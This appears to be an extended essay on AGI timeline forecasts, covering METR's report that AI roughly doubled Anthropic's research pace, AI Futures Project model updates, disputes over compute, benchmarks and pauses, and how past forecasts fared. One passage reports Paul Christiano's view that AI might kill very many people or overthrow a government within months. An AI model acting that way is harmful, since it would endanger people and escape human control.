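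The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. In December 2025, the middle 80% of Lifland's forecast for the arrival of the automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo, who usually gives the earliest dates in the group, gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

The forecasts moved later in December 2025 mostly because of repairs to the model. AI Futures Project attributes the move to earlier dates in April 2026 to METR's new task suite, strong results from new models, Kokotajlo's cut in the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his lower requirement for the automated coder. In August the new methods changed the dates only slightly. The November change was the largest and came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic.

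### The November update

Lifland and colleagues start from two of METR's estimates, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert these into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's benchmark figure of 1.9. Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is harder than making labour 1.7 times as productive, because part of the progress comes from chips. If *a* is 0.5, labour has to become 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress that much.

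METR's estimates imply that AI reached this speed-up five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. But in February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. According to a comment discussed at Second Thoughts, uplift, the measure most relevant to the loop, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Either AI's contribution to research grew enormously in nine months, or the earlier estimate was much too low, or METR's is too high.

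The post then forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's shares of research work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
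| Extend staff members' own reports of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The authors also tried keeping only the simulations with a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. These gave later dates, because in most runs that reach 1.7 so early, AI's contribution grows faster than those two figures imply. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

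The methods agree fairly well but aren't independent, since nearly all use Anthropic's data, filtered through METR's report or the company's own publications. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also say their interpretation of the speed-up depends on METR being right, and the public can't check most of METR's evidence.

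That condition matters because such a speed-up was very unlikely under the authors' own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given it less than a 4% chance. Suppose someone started from that 4%, and thought METR had a 60% chance of reporting what it did if the speed-up was real and a 10% chance if the true figure was lower. The report should raise her estimate that the speed-up is real to 20%, whereas keeping only the simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 treats it as certain.

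The surprise can fairly be counted against the model, and its authors do think it was wrong. A forecaster who never fully trusted the model's 4% should move further towards METR's estimate. But if she decides that the model's inputs or structure are faulty, she also has less reason to trust its predictions after filtering, including the date of February 2027.

### How strong the evidence from Anthropic is

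METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied benchmark scores for the company's unreleased models. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

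The interval covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

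METR names other weaknesses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. However, further automation could soon make 1.9 an underestimate. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

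The share of the acceleration due to AI is the least certain number. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence. The 80% figure is an explicit guess, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI's share were 40%, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.36 rather than 1.7, which is close to what some informed people already expected. The blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had predicted between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year.

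Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the average at about 12 times for people using the company's most capable internal model, twice what they had reported a few months before. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. If they were accurate, though, they would weaken the case for an explosion. Research labour would have become 12 times as productive while AI sped up overall progress only 1.7-fold, which implies an *a* of about 0.2, and the loop would then accelerate only if *r* were nearly 5. Staff are more likely to be overestimating their gains, and some of the benefit may not have reached the benchmark scores yet. But a forecaster who treats the 12-fold figure as a sign of rapid automation must also accept that it implies strong bottlenecks.

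Anthropic's own measurements are lower than METR's, but the gap is smaller than its public statements suggested. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low in July, but finds it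 plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A forecast depends much more on whether the speed-up will keep growing than on whether it is now 1.8 or 2. The most useful series for judging that may be the automation levels that Lifland and colleagues extrapolate. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is striking, even though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But if that 26% had taken people no time and the rest had gone no faster than before, research would have sped up by a factor of at most 1.35. The remaining 74% presumably includes the hardest work. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown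 Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Extrapolating the automation levels in a straight line assumes that this work will be automated at the same rate as the easier part.

### Whether real research keeps up with the benchmarks

Naam calculates that AI has very short time horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google, which implies that benchmark scores can rise while AI's usefulness to researchers improves slowly. He attributes this to the benchmarks' reliance on tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR's index for Anthropic also relies on such tasks, so on his view, a doubling of its growth rate would not mean that useful research ability is growing twice as fast.

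However, Naam's data come from other companies. He says Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, so he can't test his view at the company where METR found the acceleration.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is a half to a third of its horizon on METR's suite, and reports no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. At four months per doubling, a gap of that size delays a forecast by four to six months, compared with 20 months for Naam's OpenAI figure. The estimates differ partly because Naam compares real work with projections from METR's chart at 80% reliability, and those projections can be wrong even if the tests are sound.

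Redwood Research also found a gap in the other direction on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. AI's 50% horizon on these tasks seems to be about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, while the group had expected it to be about four times longer. AI research contains plenty of work like this, such as making a training program run faster without changing its results. It also contains decisions that take months to prove right or wrong. If companies can turn many of those decisions into tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the loop could speed up before AI has anything like human judgement. If they can't, people will remain the bottleneck however fast AI does the rest, and the superhuman AI researcher will come later than the benchmark trends suggest.

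## Why informed forecasters still disagree

Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's November report, in a statement Zvi quotes. Ramez Naam discusses the same report and still thinks the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Both men follow the field closely. Published dates differ partly because forecasters define their terms differently and disagree about whether automated research compounds. Much of the remaining spread comes from three disputes about technology and money, and from different guesses about whether anyone will deliberately slow AI down.

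### Recent statements

Company leaders tend to give early dates. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and now chairs it, has changed his several times within a year. In December 2025 he said that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By June 2026 his forecast was three to five years, give or take a year, according to the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October he said two to three years in Mint's profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, which gives his definition of AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. The midpoint of his range thus moved about four years earlier in ten months, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents that carry out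 multi-step tasks. A range of years alone doesn't show whether he means an even chance or near certainty.

OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it. This is a target, whereas Hassabis has given a forecast. A company can sincerely aim for a date it thinks it will probably miss, so March 2028 may not be OpenAI's median forecast.

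The most alarming recent statements are about disasters, which could happen before AGI under many definitions of the term. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that AI will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, says some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones, which quotes them both, adds that even most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years, not a few months.

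Sceptics more often criticise other people's dates than offer their own. Gary Marcus called the *AI 2027* scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, gives more of an argument. In Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on the later dates forecast in winter 2025–26, he says that many people pushed back their forecasts that year because they saw how uneven AI's performance was. He also expects the inertia of the real world to delay any complete change in society. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, doubts in the same report that "AGI" still means much now that AI systems are already fairly general, and if he is right, there is little reason to forecast a date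 for it.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks when 15 forecasters expect machines to be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. They include Hassabis, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself. FutureSearch admits that it is a stretch to say some of the 15 use this definition. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a forecast moved it earlier.

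People who learn of the same events at the same time tend to revise their forecasts together, so 15 forecasts amount to far fewer than 15 independent opinions. FutureSearch also points out that a consistent forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to say 2029 next month, she already has grounds for saying it today. Yet the forecaster who wrote the FutureSearch post felt in April that he knew which way he would move next. Hassabis, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project have all moved their dates earlier since then, which suggests that forecasters were reacting too slowly to what they already knew.

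### What people stand to gain, and what they can see

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, ETV Bharat reports, and it stands to gain if investors believe its products will soon transform the economy. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but it used Anthropic's models for free and needs the company's cooperation to do such work again. Mother Jones reports that critics have therefore questioned whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic.

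Some companies also have reasons to play down the pace of AI progress. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Anthropic has committed to a safety policy with a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Cotra, quoted by Zvi, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. A company in that position has a reason to report a smaller speed-up. Bloggers on both sides have readers who expect a certain kind of post.

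These interests are a reason to check a forecast, but they don't refute it, and they explain less than people suppose. Hassabis had much the same reasons to sound urgent in December 2025 and the following October, so his position may help explain why his dates are early, but it can't easily explain why they moved by four years.

Forecasters' access to evidence probably matters more. Staff at AI companies use models that nobody outside has tried. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 with one of its models, and METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae. Insiders who trust what they have seen will therefore disagree with outsiders who discount what they can't check,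 though both may be reasoning well.

Publishing the evidence would narrow this gap, and Cotra has called for much more of it. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He has also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

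### Learning on the job and untidy work

An AI model doesn't get better at a job over several months the way a new employee does, because its underlying knowledge stays fixed after training. It can keep notes and reread them, but its abilities stay the same. In April Hassabis named continual learning as one of the problems still to be solved, along with memory and lapses in basic reasoning. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, worries that notes may turn out to be a poor substitute for learning, and that AI's other limitations may be hiding how poor a substitute they are.

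The sceptics' case is strongest for work that nobody can check automatically. Zvi's *AI #196*, a roundup of news from late November 2026, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same roundup describes AI as still remarkably bad at writing. A computer can't check an essay the way it checks a Lean proof, and most office work is like the essay in this respect.

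Alexander thinks AI is already intelligent enough for most knowledge work, in the sense that it can answer questions in quantum physics. It falls short because it gets confused, invents facts, lacks initiative and has a weak grasp of its own situation. He thinks these faults are shrinking about as fast as time horizons are growing, though he admits this is a subjective impression.

AI research may also need less learning on the job than other work does. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A company that trains a new model every month or two could teach each one what its predecessors had learnt. This would be an impractical way for a small law firm to train an assistant, but an AI company owns both the work and the model. Someone could therefore accept all the sceptics' complaints about ordinary jobs and still expect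 a superhuman AI researcher soon. Hassabis has his own list of unsolved problems but still shortened his forecast, since the list doesn't cover how long the solutions will take.

An employer could test whether an AI agent learns on the job by giving it the same job for six months, without retraining it, and comparing its mistakes in the first and sixth months. If the agent improved about as much as a new recruit would, sceptics of short timelines would lose one of their best arguments. If agents were still making the same mistakes at the end of 2027 as in their first week on a job, people who now expect AI to do all white-collar work by then would have been wrong about what that work requires.

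### Chips, power and money after 2028

Developers can't keep enlarging their training runs at the recent rate indefinitely, because each run costs more than the last and needs more chips and electricity. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. 澎湃新闻 reports that Hassabis already called computing power the biggest bottleneck in April 2026.

How much a shortage would delay AGI depends on whether researchers need ever more chips to find better algorithms. The measured growth rates given earlier were 3.6 times a year for computing and about 3 for algorithms. To compare the two cases, suppose that growth in computing falls to 1.5 times a year.

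| | Growth of effective compute per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rates continue | 10.7 times | 1.9 years |
| Computing slows, algorithms don't | 4.5 times | 3.1 years |
| Algorithms slow to 1.5 times as well | 2.3 times | 5.7 years |

The shortage is a minor problem in the second row, but in the third it could delay AGI by many years. The third possibility is one of Alexander's reasons for expecting later dates, because algorithmic progress may have depended more on computing power than he had assumed.

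There is some evidence from 2026 for each row. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which suggests that progress in ideas can speed up on its own. When the acceleration first appeared, Todd suggested that Anthropic may instead have made an unusually big jump in training compute, because Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessors and so was probably about five times as large. A jump like that brings later gains forward, and a company can't repeat it every year. METR's statement, if correct, counts against this explanation.

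It is also unclear whether new methods will keep arriving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures had accelerated, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Forecasters who expect AGI soon will see reasoning models as the latest in a series of such advances, while those who expect a long wait will see them as one good idea whose gains will run out.

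AI companies could run short of money before they run short of chips. The stock market fell so far in November that President Trump intervened, according to Zvi. One bad month is weak evidence about spending in 2028, but AI companies rely partly on investors to fund new data centres, and a long slump would make those investors more cautious.

The possibility of a shortage tends to spread a forecaster's probability over a longer period, because a shortage doesn't affect the date if AGI comes first but may delay it for a long time otherwise. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The second 25% of his probability covers seven years, and the third covers eleven. He attributes dates after 2045 mainly to the chance that he is wrong about everything.

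Nobody can yet test directly whether AI will keep improving at the same rate after growth in computing power slows. But companies could help settle the question sooner. In November OpenAI published figures on how much better its models had become at predicting text over time, and asked other developers to do the same. If each company also disclosed the computing power used for each model, outsiders could work out how much of the improvement came from new ideas and how much from more computing power.

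### From benchmarks to paid work

The anonymous post *METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI could reach the top of METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast pace of progress since 2024 could slow in 2026 or 2027, or AGI is close.

Naam thinks the problem is the benchmarks, because their tasks are much tidier than real work. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can now do by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that a gap of that size is only about seven doublings, which would take just over two years at four months each. A constant gap would therefore delay AGI but would not make it remote. Naam's case depends more on his claim that the gap is growing, which Redwood Research's smaller estimate, discussed earlier, does not support.

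Businesses may take years to adopt AI that can already do a job. Alexander gives a 50% chance that half of all knowledge-work jobs will have gone to AI within ten years of AGI, and a 25% chance within three. He reasons from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and from the faster growth of AI companies' revenue. Regulation could lengthen the delay, and he notes that it has set the self-driving car company Waymo back about five years. But AGI could speed up its own adoption by doing the installation and maintenance that businesses had to find people to do for computers, and by training the staff.

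AI companies face little of the delay that slows adoption in the rest of the economy when they use their own models for research. Alexander's median estimate is that AI plainly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields will arrive four years after AGI, so he expects superhuman AI before ordinary AGI has finished spreading through the economy. Observers can therefore be right that AI has changed their own offices little, even if others are right to report more change inside an AI laboratory.

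The two sides don't always understand each other's reasons. Alexander considers the staff of Epoch AI the smartest people he knows of who expect late dates. He wrote that their view seemed to be based mostly on the difficulty of adoption, but later added a note that someone from Epoch AI had told him this was not true.

Better data on real work could settle more of this dispute than argument has. OpenAI has published success rates for its staff's own AI tasks twice, in September and November 2026, and Google has done so once. A year of monthly figures from several companies, including Anthropic, would be very informative if they were collected by a fixed method. If the time horizon on real tasks doubled every four months, it would rise eightfold in that year, and Naam would have to give up his main objection. If it hardly rose while benchmark scores kept climbing, forecasters would have to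 stop extrapolating from the benchmarks.

### Deliberate delay

Forecasters who agree about all of this can still give different dates if they disagree about what governments and companies will do. Many forecasts, including the latest one by Lifland and colleagues, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues urge the industry to pause, so they hope people will prevent what they forecast.

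Companies have already slowed down a little. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, and on 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow its work to gain "an extra year or two" for safety measures to catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports, while Trump, like Huang, disagreed. The pace seems to have changed little so far. In October, METR still found Anthropic progressing at about twice its historical rate, and OpenAI released two more models in November.

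A long delay would probably need an agreement between governments. If the United States decided today to seek a pause and opened talks with China, Alexander thinks there is a 15% chance that the talks would produce a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. The overall chance of such a pause is lower, because the United States would first have to want it. But he also gives a 50% chance that, before it is too late to stop a hostile AI, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as COVID did in March 2020. After such a "warning shot", governments might agree to things that look impossible now.

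Even a modest chance of delay changes a forecast noticeably. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if nobody slows it down, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2030. If she then decides that there is a 30% chance of a three-year delay, her new probability for 2030 is 70% of her old probability for 2030 plus 30% of her old probability for 2027. This is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%.

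| By the end of | Chance of AGI with no slowdown | Chance with a possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 21% |
| 2028 | 50% | 35% |
| 2029 | 62% | 43% |
| 2030 | 70% | 58% |
| 2031 | 76% | 68% |
| 2032 | 80% | 75% |

Her median moves from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2030, almost a year and a half later. The average delay is only 0.3 × 3 years, or about eleven months, but the median moves further because so much of her probability was in 2027 and 2028. The shift is smaller for a flatter distribution. If Alexander's figures leave out slowdowns, the same 30% chance of a three-year slowdown would move his median of 2034 by about a year.

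The calculation assumes that a delay is equally likely however fast AI progresses, which is doubtful. Rapid progress might frighten governments into acting, but it would also leave them less time to act. A three-year pause might also delay AGI by less than three years, because researchers could keep finding better algorithms and factories could keep making chips in the meantime.

Forecasters could agree more closely about the delay from a deliberate slowdown if they could measure it. OpenAI has proposed using its figures on text prediction to let outsiders see whether companies that promised to slow down had done so. If those figures levelled off at several companies, or if governments signed an agreement that included inspections of large training runs, forecasters who now assume full-speed development would have to move their dates later. If 2027 passes with more promises and no change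 in the pace, forecasters who have been adding years for a slowdown should remove those years.

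## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Most dates in current forecasts are still ahead, but people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of their deadlines have passed. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a computer would pass for a person in about 30% of short conversations. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That is close to the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the latest AI Impacts survey puts 57 years after Simon's deadline. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took until 1997.

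### Twenty years away

An old joke says that AI is always about twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 95 published dates that the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group, had collected. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the year by which the predictor gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, if there was one, or the middle of a range.

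Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Of the 33 non-expert predictions, 13 (39%) did the same. Armstrong and Sotala called this clustering "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. They found no support for the joke that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

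Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time frames were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same biases. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only predictions with fairly short time frames could have failed by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, still hasn't failed. A predicted date that stays twenty years away doesn't prove bad reasoning either. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year should always put the median twenty years ahead.

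Armstrong and Sotala made a mistake when they compared experts' predictions with those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data have no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Both agree that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

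| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thinks every group except "everyone else" still favours dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he calls the data incredibly sparse. AGI researchers and futurists favoured that range much more strongly than other AI researchers, who were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years ahead as one within it.

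Published predictions are also a poor sample of what researchers believed, and the confident, failed predictions that people remember were probably never the typical view. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, notes that optimists about AGI are more likely to work on it and that predictions of early dates are more likely to be published. When the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

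### Task dates from the researcher surveys

The AI Impacts surveys asked for dates for individual tasks as well as for HLMI, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the combined forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of translating languages about as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, writing a good high-school essay by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. Chatbots could write the essay by 2023, three years early. Translation was on time or slightly early. The truck-driving forecast can't be judged yet, and driverless trucks so far work on only a few routes.

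In 2023, survey respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents now handle much larger software jobs, so 2028 was very probably too late for both tasks.

The biggest miss is in mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which experts may need years to validate. In November, Claude and a human mathematician followed with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which was checked by computer and so doesn't need such a long validation. LEAP's experts came closer, though their forecast was for a condition that is easier to meet.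 *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann Hypothesis to illustrate what forecasters can't predict. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight, which comes unpredictably. Someone who wanted to predict when AI would arrive by extrapolating computing power had to show that no insight was missing. The proof complicates the distinction, because years of grind on language models eventually produced a system that could help with a problem mathematicians thought needed insight. It doesn't settle whether AGI needs an insight that today's systems lack.

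### Superforecasters, experts and enthusiasts

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities for four AI results that have since happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts of the two main groups.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
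| Its actual score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

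Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, at least when forecasters were judged individually. This is some support for trend extrapolation, although the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

Forecasts on LEAP's early questions have also been too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the median forecast for 2026 was 14%, and AI has reached 33%. Todd puts the score at 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps on a different version of the test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters forecast 60% or more for 2030. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic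 to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that it had reached $100 billion by July.

People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI scored 421 mostly junior forecasters on their predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
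| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
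| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were close on three of the five benchmarks and too low on the other two. They had some help, since OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath while the survey was open. Their largest error was about money. They also misjudged how much the public would worry about AI, which suggests that being good at predicting technical progress doesn't make people good at predicting how society reacts.

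### AI 2027 and its authors

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories to get the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over the 15 predictions individually gives 75%.

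In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from no longer counting the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench. The update also reports misses that a percentage can't capture. In the scenario, for example, China merges its AI projects and concentrates on acquiring chips during 2026, but there is little sign of that.

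Kokotajlo converts the pace into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. His results imply that the scenario reaches an automated coder about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's speed, those 20 months become 27, which gives mid-2027, and at 60% they become 33, which gives early 2028. The method assumes that everything moves at the same speed, but revenue was ahead of schedule while AI's contribution to research, which matters most to the rest of the scenario, was well behind.

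The authors graded their own work, but they published the items so that others could check. Kokotajlo had also described the next five years in a 2021 forecast that Astral Codex Ten considers almost entirely right. The exceptions included American controls on chip exports and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, both of which came sooner than he had predicted.

### What executives promised

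Several short-term forecasts by company leaders have been wrong. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions, had graded five by September, four of them as misses. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The fourth was by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

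One correct prediction in five is a poor score, but the website selects the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. The score also depends on the grading rules. Its grade for Hinton depends on how many radiologists have jobs, although he also made a claim about accuracy. Altman's prediction about agents is counted as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a similar prediction of their own, that coding agents would begin to transform programming in 2025, as fairly accurate.

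A strict deadline can also make a forecast count as wrong when it was only early. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its predictions after twelve months, predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It recorded a miss a year later, but the prediction subsequently came true.

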